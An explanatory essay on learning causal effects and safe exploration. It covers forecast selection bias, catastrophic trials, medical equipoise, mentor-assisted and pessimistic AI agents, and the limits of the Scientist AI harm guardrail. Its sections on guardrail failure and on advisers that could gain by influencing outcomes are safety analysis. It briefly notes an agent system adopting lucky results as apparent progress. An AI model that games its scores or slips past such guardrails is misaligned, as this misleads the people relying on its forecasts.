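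These rates don't transfer easily to an adviser on hiring or mergers. With two actions and an exploration rate of 10%, the less favoured action is chosen with probability 0.05. Estimating its success rate to within five percentage points takes more than 1,900 decisions, even with self-normalised weights. A company that makes 50 such decisions a year would need almost 39 years.

### Why the best forecast is usually too high

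With so few tries, many forecasts will contain large errors, and the action with the best forecast tends to be one whose forecast is too favourable. Suppose ten suppliers all deliver 60% of their orders on time, and the adviser's estimate for each has an independent error with a standard error of five percentage points. The largest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard errors, or 7.7 points. The supplier that looks best therefore appears to deliver about 68% on time, even though each estimate is right on average. The overstatement is about 2.8 points with two suppliers and about 12.5 points with a hundred.

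Rarely tried actions are affected most because their estimates vary most. Suppose the company has placed 2,400 orders with one of the ten suppliers and only 96 with each of the others. The standard error is one point for the familiar supplier and five points for each of the rest. If all ten are equally good, one of the nine unfamiliar suppliers will still have the best estimate more than 99% of the time.

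Random choice and correct weights don't prevent this, because the error comes from luck, not a confounder. Further orders from the apparent winner would correct its forecast, but a one-off decision, such as a merger, produces no further results.

The same problem affects programs that improve themselves by trial and error. *AutoLR* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that proposes and tests changes to a recommendation program, and reports 1,586 completed tests. When a change does well by luck, the system may adopt it as the standard for later comparisons. The paper calls this the "KEEP ratchet" and warns that it can create apparent progress that nobody can reproduce.

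One remedy is to choose the action with one part of the data and estimate its success rate with another. Luck in the first part then doesn't affect the estimate from the second, but each part has less data, so both the choice and the estimate are noisier.

An adviser can also shrink each estimate towards the average. Suppose suppliers' true rates vary around 60% with a standard deviation of five points, and the standard error of an estimate is also five points. On average, half of an estimate's departure from 60% is then luck, so an estimate of 70% should become a forecast of 65%. If the standard error is ten points, four fifths of the departure is luck and the forecast should be 62%. A proper scoring rule rewards an adviser for this, because the shrunken forecasts are closer to the truth on average. But the right amount of shrinking depends on how much suppliers really differ, which the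 company may have to guess. Shrinking also can't distinguish a lucky supplier from an excellent one, so the company still has to place more orders to find out.

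## What can be done when a random action could be catastrophic?

Suppose an action succeeds 59% of the time and ends in disaster 1% of the time. Estimating its success rate to within five percentage points takes about 97 tries, which cause 0.97 disasters on average. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99⁹⁷, or about 62%. Lowering the exploration rate doesn't change these figures. It spreads the tries over more decisions, from 970 at a propensity of 0.1 to 9,700 at a propensity of 0.01, which helps only if someone can stop exploring after the first disaster.

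The chooser also learns little about the risk of disaster from the 97 tries. There is a 38% chance that no disaster occurs, in which case an adviser that forecasts the plain average would put the risk at zero. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1%, the chooser needs 299 tries in a row without a disaster. If the true risk is 1%, there is a 95% chance that at least one of those tries ends in disaster. Showing that the risk is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tries.

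### Draws that nobody carries out

Hudson objects to full support because people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random. Suppose a program gives a risky software patch a 1% probability of being installed, but the engineer on duty cancels the installation whenever the 1% draw comes up. The true probability is then zero, so nobody learns what the patch does, and an adviser that expects the cancellation has no reason to forecast the patch's effects honestly.

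Occasional refusals can be more misleading, because they still leave some data. If the engineer cancels only the draws for old machines, on which the patch works less often, the record makes the patch look better than it is. As with a safety filter, the remedy is to exclude those machines before the draw. The forecast then applies only to new machines.

York, Dahleh and Parkes (2021), in *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment*, try to avoid the random draw. They note that giving every option some chance of being chosen at random is hard to accept for construction projects and loans. In their scheme, several people who know the would-be borrowers forecast who will repay. The lender combines the forecasts and lends to the most promising borrowers. Because the forecasters don't see each other's reports, each has to allow for the possibility that any borrower will get a loan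 and that the lender will then check the forecast.

If the lender requires a 60% chance of repayment and pays only for forecasts about loans it makes, a forecaster who believes the chance is 50% gains by saying 61%. York and colleagues use a scoring rule whose expected payment for an honest forecast is lowest at the lender's threshold, so exaggerating a bad borrower's chance of repayment doesn't raise the forecaster's expected payment. But the scheme works only when there is real doubt about the decision. If everyone knows an action would be ruinous, nobody expects the chooser to take it, and the incentive disappears. The scheme also produces no data about actions the chooser rejects.

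### Decisions that come only once

A company deciding on a merger has no series of similar cases to average over. If it gives the merger a propensity of 0.01, the weighted estimate of the merger's success rate will be 10,000% if the draw picks the merger and it succeeds, and 0% otherwise. The two-supplier company could justify its trial orders by the 8,000 later orders that benefited from them, but this company has no later mergers that would benefit from a trial.

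A random draw can still give the adviser a reason to be honest in a single decision. The adviser must commit to its forecasts before the draw, and importance weighting makes honesty its best policy on average over the possible draws. But if the company gives a ruinous merger a 1% chance of being drawn, it accepts a 1% chance of ruin to get honest forecasts. Competing advisers or a share in the profits would usually be a better way to get them.

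Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) describe an extreme case, the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. One action leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and the learner can't tell beforehand which is which. No learning method can guarantee a good result, because the first action permanently determines the rewards. Any guarantee requires outside information, either from prior knowledge or from someone the learner can ask.

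### Exploring only among acceptable actions

If the chooser can tell which actions are too dangerous, it can leave them out of the draw. Hudson proves that this needn't spoil the incentives for the remaining actions, provided at least two advisers compete for zero-sum scores and the chooser believes the more favourable forecast for each action. The rule for the draw must meet three conditions:

- Making an action's forecast more favourable never removes that action from the draw.
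- Making an action's forecast less favourable never removes any other action from the draw.
- If an action is outside the draw and stays there, changing its forecast doesn't alter the other actions' probabilities.

If the first two conditions hold, then in any equilibrium every adviser forecasts correctly for every action in the draw. By Hudson's Theorem 9, if the third condition also holds, the draw probabilities are the same as if all the advisers had been honest about everything. Misreports therefore can't bring a terrible action into the draw or keep an acceptable one out.

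Suppose a company has three versions of a patch. The true chance of a serious outage is 0.1% for version A, 0.5% for B and 30% for C. The company excludes any version with a forecast above 1%. Of the rest, it installs the one with the lowest forecast 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random from the others. If both advisers put B at 5%, the company never installs it. Either adviser could then report the true 0.5%, which would make B eligible for the random pick, and gain about 0.002 Brier points from its rival each time the company installs B. If an adviser puts C at 0.9%, the company sometimes installs C, and the adviser loses about 0.085 points to an honest rival each time.

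The third condition stops advisers from influencing the choice with forecasts that nobody will check. A company would violate it by exploring B more often whenever C looked especially bad.

The theorem guarantees only that the forecasts will put C on the right side of the line. The advisers could put its risk at 5% or 90% without gaining or losing anything. Hudson thinks it's useful just to know that an action is too bad to consider. But the company couldn't use these forecasts to decide how much to spend on making C safer.

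The assumption that every adviser knows the true probabilities is also riskier here. If one adviser sincerely but wrongly puts C at 0.5%, the company adds C to the draw even if the other adviser forecasts 30%. The mistaken adviser loses points, but only after the company has installed C. Many choosers would rather believe the gloomier forecast, but then one adviser could keep a good action out of the draw forever by forecasting a disaster, because nobody would ever test that forecast.

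### What medicine counts as acceptable

Medical ethics has a standard, called equipoise, for when treatments may be assigned at random. *Evidence-based uncertainty* (Fernandes, Patino and Ferreira, 2026) defines it as genuine, rational uncertainty about whether one treatment is better than another, and considers randomisation defensible only when it exists. An early version required each doctor to have no preference. *Does equipoise exist for masking children for COVID-19?* recounts Benjamin Freedman's 1987 argument that this would rule out most trials, because doctors nearly always have a preference. He proposed "clinical equipoise", which requires uncertainty in the expert community as a whole.

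Random assignment can be ethical even when expert opinion isn't evenly split. Baas, Pin and colleagues (2026), in *Rejoinder*, consider a treatment that 40% of experts favour. They argue that if those experts may ethically give it to all their patients, it can't be unethical to give patients some chance of receiving it. The treatments needn't be equally likely either. But it would be unethical to assign people care that not even a reasonable minority of experts would recommend.

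Confounded forecasts don't end equipoise. In the invented hospital, the forecasts favoured home over intensive care, but this was no evidence that patients would do better at home. (There would still be no case for a random draw among severe patients, because their doctors had good reason to believe that intensive care saved lives.)

The standard also rules out some trials for being too small. *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* reports Nicolas Fillion's argument that a trial must be able to disturb, or at least help disturb, the equipoise it starts from. An exploration rate so low that the forecasts would take decades to become useful might fail this test, even if every option in the draw is acceptable.

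High stakes alone don't rule out a trial. In *Preserving equipoise and performing randomised trials for COVID-19 social distancing interventions*, Cristea, Naudet and Ioannidis (2020) argue for trials of measures such as school closures and bans on gatherings. Governments had defended these measures with models and observational data, which Cristea and colleagues consider much less credible than they seemed, and there was real uncertainty about the measures' benefits and harms.

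### Do people object to the draw itself?

People affected by a decision may dislike random choice even between options they would accept. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, ran 16 studies across nine areas of life, with 5,873 participants. In a typical study, one group judged policy A, another judged policy B, and a third judged an experiment that assigned people to A or B at random. The experiment received lower ratings than either policy.

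In *Experimentation Aversion*, Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) explain how this could happen without any dislike of experiments. Suppose 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts. Then 30% would object to a dairy dessert and 30% to a peanut dessert, but 60% would object to a random choice between them. The fair comparison is therefore between the experiment and whichever option each person likes least. Dietvorst and colleagues estimated this for seven of the nine scenarios and found average ratings of 3.48 for the experiments and 3.44 for the least-liked options. They argue that the other two scenarios have different flaws. In one, only the description of the experiment reveals that a hospital director is withholding a potentially life-saving reminder from some doctors.

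Heck, Chabris and colleagues then asked the same people about both policies and the experiment, in five studies summarised in *Is randomization repugnant?* (2020). They concluded that some people do object to an experiment while approving of both policies. Nina Mazar, Christian Elbæk and Panagiotis Mitkidis later repeated the original research once exactly and six times with changes, and concluded that the aversion doesn't generalise. In *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* (2023), Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli reply that the exact repeat did find the aversion, and that the other six changed too many things at once to show why the results differed.

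The aversion therefore seems real in some situations, but nobody has established how common it is. Even a mistaken belief in it could do harm. Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* quotes the original researchers' warning that policymakers who expect objections may give up on trials or run them in secret. However common the aversion is, the dessert example is a practical problem for choosers, because the more people a draw affects, the fewer options are acceptable to all of them.

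### Withholding a change instead of imposing one

Hanson suggests randomly rejecting 5% of approved proposals, which allows exploration without ever imposing a change that looks bad. A reader's comment on *Decision Selection Bias* supports this with the idea that most changes are harmful once people have been improving something for a while.

Suppose a market approves 1,000 proposals and rejects another 1,000, and the organiser then withholds 50 of the approved ones at random. Of the 1,050 proposals that don't go ahead, the market rejected about 95%. Another reader asks whether the market would need to single out the random decisions, and these figures suggest that it would. Comparing the 50 withheld proposals with the 950 adopted ones correctly shows what adoption does for approved proposals, because only chance separates the two groups.

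If approved projects succeed 60% of the time with the proposed change and 50% without it, withholding 50 changes means five fewer successes on average. The estimated benefit has a standard error of about seven percentage points. The comparison can't show whether the market was right to reject the other 1,000.

Randomly withholding an action is cautious only if doing nothing is safe. In the invented hospital, doctors sent 180 severe cases to intensive care. Randomly sending 5% of them home instead would affect nine patients and cause about three extra deaths. Failing to evacuate people or make emergency repairs can also be catastrophic.

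### Small, reversible and staged trials

A chooser can also make each disaster smaller. If a new payment system might destroy a shop's records, a company with 100 shops can install it in one of them first. The company can also stop at the first disaster. For an action with a 20% risk, a fixed run of 97 tries would cause about 19 disasters, while stopping at the first would almost always mean just one, after five tries on average. For an action with a 1% risk, stopping reduces the expected number only from 0.97 to 0.62. Stopping doesn't help at all if the first disaster is unbearable, and a small trial doesn't help if the size of the disaster doesn't depend on the size of the trial, as with an escaped virus.

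*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) lists similar methods for AI agents, programs that choose their own actions. An agent can take only actions that will probably let it return to its current situation, or only actions that will probably lead to situations like those it has already seen. It can also explore in a simulator, as some driving systems do. All these methods need a causal model before the trial starts. A judgment that an action is reversible is itself a forecast, and it may be wrong if nobody has tried the action.

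In clinical trials, independent safety boards watch the results as they arrive. Baas and colleagues recommend writing the rules for changing a trial into its plan and leaving the board to deal with surprises. If a board departs from the plan without a clear safety reason, the results may become impossible to interpret. For a chooser, a written rule also keeps the propensities known. Staged trials are still uncommon. Baas and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found planned interim checks of the standard kind in only 74 of 54,752 registered trials. They also note that estimates from such trials can be biased, even if treatments were assigned entirely at random.

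### Why an agent can't safely try everything

Cohen and colleagues prove that it is dangerous to expect a patient agent to learn the effect of every action eventually by exploring cautiously. They study "asymptotically optimal" agents, which eventually act as well as possible from wherever they have ended up, in any world a computer could simulate. This standard is lenient, because an agent that falls into a trap can still meet it by acting as well as the trap allows.

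Their main theorem assumes that no course of action in the true world leads to near-maximal rewards forever. The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose the agent tries some sequence of actions only a limited number of times, although it keeps getting opportunities to try it again.
2. Some computable world fits everything the agent has seen, but in that world one more try would bring maximal rewards forever.
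3. The agent would never discover those rewards, so it wouldn't be optimal in that world. An agent that is guaranteed to be optimal in every world must therefore keep trying every sequence.
4. If one of the sequences destroys the agent with a probability of at least r, the chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − r)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero.

The last step is to continue the calculation that gave 0.99⁹⁷ indefinitely. The agent can avoid destruction only if it eventually runs out of recognisable opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call an agent without these opportunities "incapacitated", because almost anything that can act effectively in the real world has them.

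The theorem covers only agents with a guarantee for every computable world, so it doesn't imply that a little exploration is fatal. A program that explores a few photos or advertisements has no such guarantee. Neither does an ideal Bayesian agent, because it may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable. A chooser in a dangerous world should therefore give up on eventually learning what every action would do.

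### Asking a mentor

Another option is to leave risky exploration to someone who knows better. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do at any step. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent tries to maximise its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe, which is the product of these chances.

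The first result is that, in the worst case, an agent that asks for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. A second, positive result needs two assumptions. First, the mentor's way of choosing must be simple enough to learn, in a precise sense from learning theory. Second, what is safe in one situation must be nearly as safe in similar ones. If the agent is in situation x and copies what the mentor did in situation x′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe must change by at most L times the distance between x and x′, for some constant L. The agent can then ask only in unfamiliar situations. As the number of decisions grows, its total extra risk compared with the mentor and its rate of asking both approach zero.

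The 2025 paper extends this to agents that must also earn high rewards in a world with irreversible mistakes. The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of values needed to describe a situation, n, increases. The bound on the total loss over T decisions grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring constants. After a million decisions, the bound on the average loss per decision falls to about 3% of its initial level for n = 1, but only to 53% for n = 10.

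This approach is better at producing safe actions than at producing causal forecasts. In the 2024 model, the agent never observes how good an action was, so it learns what the mentor would do but not what the alternatives would cause. The model also assumes that the mentor bases her decisions only on what the agent sees. A real mentor may know more, and her private information would be a hidden confounder.

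### Acting on the worst plausible forecast

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a deliberately pessimistic agent that can defer to a mentor. The agent keeps a list of possible worlds with a probability for each. At every step, it takes the most probable worlds until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, say 95%, and finds the plan whose worst result across those worlds is best. It hands the decision to the mentor if the mentor might do much better, or if every plan could lead to zero reward.

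Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while its chance of asking for help approaches zero. Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened, such as an explosion at a plant. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause E, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

(1 − β)/(c · w),

where w is the probability that the agent initially gives to the true world. The constant c compares this with the probability it gives to a false world that is identical until E happens and has zero reward forever afterwards. Because E has never happened, both worlds fit the record equally well, and no amount of data can rule out the false one. If β is high enough, the false world stays among those the agent considers, so the agent avoids E. The designers don't have to describe E or even think of it.

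The required pessimism can be extreme. If w is 0.1 and c is 0.01, keeping the probability below 1% requires a β of at least 99.999%. Cohen and Hutter point out that watching the mentor for a long time first would raise the probability of the true world. They also assume that the true world and the mentor's actual policy are on the agent's lists from the start, and that the event isn't too complex to compute. The agent is idealised, and nobody could run it except with very simple lists of worlds.

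The mentor must also be safe. Cohen and Hutter warn against relying on a mentor to spot and veto dangerous plans, because a person may not recognise that a complicated plan is dangerous. Yet the same person might never carry out such a plan, because it is so complicated. Asking mentors what they would do can therefore be safer than asking them to approve what the agent proposes.

The agent can still do better than its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and another worth 1/2, and the agent learns to take the better one more than half the time. In that case, though, the agent has seen the mentor take both actions. The safety theorem applies equally to good events that have never happened, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably not be the first to try a promising new treatment. It would leave that to the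 mentor, but it consults the mentor less and less often.

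## Can causal effects be learned without random actions?

Some actions are too dangerous for any random draw, and most old records come from choosers who never made one. An adviser can still work out causal effects from such records if they include every confounder. It compares cases that were alike when the chooser acted, then averages over all kinds of case in their true proportions. Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026), in *Causal Foundation Models*, give the standard formula:

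P(Y | do(a)) = Σ_x P(Y | A=a, x) · P(x)

In the invented hospital, x is severity, and 20% of patients are severe. The formula gives a risk of death of 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 5% = 8% in intensive care and 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5% = 14% at home, which are the true risks.

Importance weighting gives the same answer. Dividing each group's deaths in intensive care by that group's propensity and adding the results gives 36/0.9 + 4/0.1 = 80 deaths per thousand patients. But here nobody recorded the propensities at the time, so the hospital has to estimate them from the data it has.

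This adjustment needs two conditions, no hidden confounder and full support. Stith and colleagues add that one case's outcome must not depend on what happens to the others, and that the action must not come in versions with different effects. If the hospital sent all 1,000 patients to intensive care, it might run out of nurses, and then more than 8% would die. A random draw wouldn't prevent that either, but it would guarantee that there is no hidden confounder. Stith and colleagues call that assumption untestable in practice when the data are purely observational.

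### Accidents that resemble experiments

Sometimes an outside event changes which action is chosen, for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Suppose the intensive care unit is full on some days. Patients who fall ill on those days are much like other patients, but fewer of them get intensive care. Full days then work like the coin-flip recommendations to the purchasing manager, and the same calculation gives the effect on patients whose treatment depended on a free bed. The calculation fails if doctors are also more tired when the unit is full and give everyone worse care.

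An adviser's own cutoff can produce a natural experiment too. Suppose a hospital phones every discharged patient whose forecast risk of returning is above 30%. Patients at 29% and 31% hardly differ, but only those at 31% get a call. If 30% of the patients at 29% return and 22% of those at 31% do, the call probably prevents about eight returns per hundred patients near the cutoff. Patients at 60% all get a call, so we can't learn from this comparison what would happen to them without one.

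When a whole region or school adopts a policy at once, researchers often compare changes over time. If the pass rate rises from 60% to 66% in schools that ban phones and from 61% to 64% in schools that don't, the estimated effect of the ban is the difference between the two changes, or three percentage points. This assumes that without the ban both groups would have improved by the same amount, which is doubtful if the schools that banned phones also hired better head teachers that year.

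### When the records leave a range

If there is no natural experiment and the chooser's reasons are unknown, the records may still limit what the effect can be. Suppose a company's engineers installed a patch on 800 of 1,000 machines, which they picked for reasons they didn't write down. Of the 800 patched machines, 720 ran for a month without crashing, as did 60 of the 200 unpatched machines.

Nobody knows how the other 200 machines would have run with the patch. At worst they would all have crashed, and at best none would. So if the engineers had patched every machine, the success rate would have been between 72% (720/1,000) and 92% (920/1,000). More records of the same kind would not narrow this range, because it comes from missing outcomes, not a small sample.

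The range can be enough to settle a choice. If the company could instead switch to a rival product with a known success rate of 70%, the patch would be better even at its worst-case rate of 72%. A rival with a 95% success rate would be better than the patch even at the patch's best-case rate of 92%. The range doesn't settle the choice if the rival's rate is between 72% and 92%.

The same records can never show whether it is better to patch every machine or none, however lopsided the results. If no machine were patched, the success rate would be between 6% and 86%, since the 800 patched machines might all have crashed or all have run well. In general, the lowest possible success rate with every machine patched can't exceed the share of machines that got the patch, here 80%. The highest possible rate with none patched can't be below that share, so the two ranges always overlap.

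To learn more, the company has to assume something about how its engineers chose which machines to patch. Suppose they chose sensibly, meaning that the patched machines do at least as well with the patch as the unpatched ones would have, and the unpatched machines do at least as well without it as the patched ones would have.

| | Every machine patched | No machine patched |
|---|---|---|
| No assumption | 72% to 92% | 6% to 86% |
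| Engineers matched sensibly | 72% to 90% | 6% to 30% |

With this assumption, patching every machine is clearly better than patching none. But the assumption needs support from outside the data. It would be false in the invented hospital, where doctors gave intensive care to the patients most likely to die there.

For rare disasters, even a narrow range can be too wide to be useful. Suppose the company patched 800 of its 1,000 machines and none of the 800 lost data. If it had patched all 1,000, the share that lost data could have been anywhere from 0% to 20%. For an action nobody has ever taken, the range is 0% to 100%, and narrowing it requires knowledge from other sources.

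An adviser could report the range itself instead of a single figure, but this would be harder to reward because proper scoring rules are poorly suited to eliciting such forecasts, as Heitzig (2026) notes in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*. Heitzig wants ranges for a different reason, which is that a forecast can affect the outcome it predicts. If a forecast of 10% would make a start-up fail and a forecast of 90% would make it succeed, a system that must give one number determines the company's future by which number it gives.

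### Models trained on invented worlds

Stith and colleagues describe "causal foundation models", a new kind of neural network meant to automate the estimation of causal effects. These networks train on a huge number of invented datasets. A known causal rule generates each dataset, so the trainers know the true effect and can correct the network's estimate. The network can then estimate the effect in a real dataset without further training. They report that such models are much faster than older methods and often more accurate.

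They still require assumptions, which are now made in choosing the invented worlds. Suppose two worlds fit the patch records equally well. In the first, 90% of the machines the engineers left alone would have run well with the patch, and in the second, none would. If the network starts with even odds on the two worlds, the records never change those odds. Its best forecast for patching every machine is therefore 81%, halfway between 90% in the first world and 72% in the second, and it stays there even after a million records, whichever world is real.

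*Do-PFN* (2025) presents one of these networks, whose training worlds include some in which the data can't determine the effect. The paper states that performance depends critically on how closely the training worlds resemble real ones, and that most of the validation so far used synthetic data. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) excludes Do-PFN from its analysis, arguing that training on worlds where the data can't determine the effect makes the network overstate its uncertainty. *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) instead designs the training worlds around a specific causal problem, which gives more precise answers if the user has picked the right problem. A user who doesn't know whether there is a hidden confounder may be better served by Do-PFN's wider uncertainty.

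### Forecasting other people's experiments

Language models can also learn about causal effects from the reports of thousands of experiments in their training data. They might therefore be able to forecast the effects of an action that the chooser has never tried, if it resembles something researchers have tested.

The best evidence that causal effects can be learned without random actions comes from economics. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave AI models the registered plans for studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and compared the models' forecasts with the results. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 of them, from 21 papers, with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. For a yes-or-no outcome that happens half the time, that is about 2.7 percentage points.

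| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| No effect | 0.040 |

Part of each error is noise in the trial's result. On the questions where Vivalt could subtract that noise, the three figures were about 0.015, 0.032 and 0.038.

The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. For five of the six models, 75% to 83% of the results fell inside ranges meant to contain 80% of them. Forecasts with wider ranges tended to have larger errors, so a chooser could use the width of the range to decide which actions are worth a trial. Vivalt recommends this use, particularly where the answer could change a decision.

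Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, found a strong correlation between forecasts and results in 70 American survey experiments with 469 effects. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85. The researchers had GPT-4 simulate the answers of representative Americans under each condition, then compared the averages. GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, but it overstated the size of the effects, by a factor of about two according to Steve Bickley of the Queensland University of Technology. Someone choosing between messages that cost the same could still use such forecasts to rank them, but it would be a mistake to use them uncorrected to decide whether an expensive programme is worth its price.

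### Forecast or memory?

If a trial's results are in a model's training data, the model can "forecast" them from memory. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 experiments, but these came from well-known economics papers that may well have been in the training data.

Sorting trials by date doesn't easily avoid the problem. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) examines forecasts of whether large cancer trials would be completed, not whether the drugs worked. The models recognised most of the trials and recalled many of the outcomes, and selecting test trials by when their results were posted couldn't rule this out. On outcomes that came after the models' training data ended, the best model still had an AUC of about 0.72, so it had some skill beyond recall. The title of *Simulated Ignorance Fails*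 (2026) indicates that telling a model to disregard what it has learned is no substitute for testing it on such later outcomes.

Of these studies, Vivalt's has the most thorough checks for leaked results. The models had no internet access and forecast results from papers that first appeared after their cutoff dates. Vivalt also searched for earlier talks, abstracts and press reports, and excluded a paper if any of its findings had come out. When told to report any results they recalled, the models did so for some of the excluded papers but none of the remaining ones. They still beat the average-effect benchmark after Vivalt removed the most accurately forecast papers, about half of the total, which suggests that a few leaked papers did not produce the advantage. Ashokkumar and colleagues also found that correlations stayed high for studies that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended.

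### Good forecasts of outcomes, poor forecasts of effects

Other studies show that a model can predict what people do and still get the effect of an intervention wrong. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) simulated the participants of two field trials that promoted Covid-19 vaccination, one in Ghana and one in Sweden. In the held-out part of the Swedish sample, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points. Four models trained on related trials and surveys estimated the effect at 45, 20, 8 and −5 points.

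Batistoni and colleagues then trained the models on a pilot sample, a fifth of the participants in each trial. The simulated vaccination rates became accurate, but the simulated effects reflected chance variation in the pilot. The estimated effect of the Swedish payment was 1.6 points in the pilot and 1.6 to 2.8 points in the models trained only on the pilot. The models' errors were no larger than chance could explain, but the same was true of a forecast that no treatment had any effect. The trials were therefore too small to show that the models had learned anything about causes.

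GPT-4o, without extra training, estimated the payment's effect at 4.2 points, which matches the published paper and not the 4.7 in the held-back sample. This apparent success is suspicious because the model came out after the paper and may have learned the figure from it. However, another model, OLMo 2, failed to reproduce the Swedish trial's results even though the trial was in its training data.

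This kind of failure barely changes accuracy scores. Batistoni and colleagues calculate that a treatment effect of five points changes the Brier score by only about 0.002. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested three small language models on a climate experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries. The models predicted individual responses almost as well as ordinary regression, with errors 1.07 times as large, but their errors about treatment effects were 2.1 times as large as regression's. When Li and Ji chose the prompt that gave the most realistic responses, the errors about treatment effects grew in eight of nine comparisons.

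These results contradict Vivalt's less than they seem to, because both teams used older or smaller models and had them imitate people one at a time, whereas Vivalt asked for the effect directly. Nobody has yet tested the newest models both ways on the same trials. Until someone does, skill at predicting outcomes is weak evidence that an adviser can predict effects, and only comparing its forecasts with randomised results can establish that ability.

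Such a comparison also covers only the kinds of action that researchers test. Vivalt's trials had detailed plans, and somebody had judged them safe and worth paying for. No experimenter would randomly assign companies to a ruinous merger, so there is no similar record of how well models forecast the effects of one.

### Scientist AI and its guardrail

The Scientist AI proposal of Bengio and colleagues is an attempt to forecast actions, including untried ones, from a fixed body of data. It starts with a prior P₀, which gives every possible causal model of the world some probability and favours simple ones. It then conditions on a dataset Dₙ of n observations to get the posterior

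Pₙ(·) = P₀(· | Dₙ).

Most text enters the dataset as "this person claimed x", so the system can assign x a low probability while still treating it as true that someone claimed x. A neural network, the Predictor, learns to approximate the posterior. Its forecast for an action averages over the causal models that remain plausible.

For untried actions, the proposal relies on the assumption that every future event shares its causal mechanism with some past event. People often reason this way. An engineer can predict that a paper bridge would collapse without testing one, because she knows how paper behaves under a load. A Predictor that understood a company's software well enough might forecast the effects of a new patch the same way.

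Before the system takes an action or releases an answer, a guardrail compares the predicted chance of a specified harm H with the chance if the system abstains:

Δ = logit P(H | do(act)) − logit P(H | do(abstain)), where logit p = ln(p/(1 − p)).

A negative Δ counts as zero. If Δ reaches a threshold α, the system abstains. With α = 0.5, the rule treats three invented cases as follows.

| Harm if it abstains | Harm if it acts | Δ | Decision |
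|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 2.31 | Abstain |
| 1% | 2% | 0.70 | Abstain |
| 50% | 60% | 0.41 | Act |

The rule allows the action that adds the most harm, ten extra cases per hundred, because when risks are small, the change in log-odds depends mainly on the relative change in risk. Bengio and colleagues assume that abstaining is the safe option and say that cases where it carries its own risks need separate analysis. Examples include the last row and a patient with severe pneumonia who is waiting for a bed.

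### Safe according to the posterior

Both probabilities in the guardrail come from the Predictor, which at best matches the posterior. Suppose the posterior gives a 1% chance to a world in which the patch erases the data on every machine the engineers left alone. The records can't rule this world out, since none of those machines ever got the patch. If the risk without the patch is 0.1%, a guardrail with α = 3 would allow the installation. If the 1% world is the real one, the company then loses the data on 200 machines, even though the Predictor matched the posterior exactly and the guardrail was applied correctly.

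The paper's main theorem doesn't cover this kind of failure. It bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the chance of harm by more than a set amount even with the guardrail in place. The theorem measures the chance of harm by the posterior, not by the true effect. Bengio and colleagues state that their theorems don't settle the separate question of whether the data allow the posterior to reflect the relevant hazards.

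They do assume that the data are informative, meaning that as the dataset grows, it reveals everything about the causal model that observation could reveal. But if the engineers never patch certain machines, observation can't distinguish between causal models that differ only in what the patch would do to those machines. The assumption can therefore hold even when the data don't determine the patch's effect on those machines.

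### Can randomised results be ordinary data?

Random trials would answer that question, but scoring an adviser on exploration rounds conflicts with how Bengio and colleagues want to train the Predictor. They forbid any training signal that rewards, penalises or selects a Predictor because of what happens after it releases its answers, and scores from exploration rounds are such a signal. They even rule out choosing among trained versions by their errors in live use, which would favour an adviser that underrates the kettle.

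Importance weighting reduces the danger, but an adviser could still gain by influencing outcomes by means other than the choice of action. The rule against feedback also applies to weighted scores.

The results of randomised actions can still be used as ordinary training data. Bengio and colleagues allow later observations, including the consequences of the Predictor's own answers, to be included in a larger dataset for a future training run. The current Predictor does not benefit from these observations, and its successor learns from them as it would from any other data.

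Even a few such records can distinguish between possibilities that a million ordinary ones can't. In the earlier example, the patch would work on either 90% or none of the machines the engineers left alone. The two possibilities were equally likely, and the forecast for patching every machine was 81%. If the company now patches a random sample of the machines left alone, a single success rules out the possibility that the patch works on none of them, and the next Predictor's forecast rises to 90%. If the first three machines all crash instead, the odds in favour of that possibility rise to 1,000 to 1, and the forecast falls to about 72%. The log has to record that the company picked the machines at random. Otherwise the Predictor must allow for the possibility that the engineers chose ones on which they expected the patch to work.

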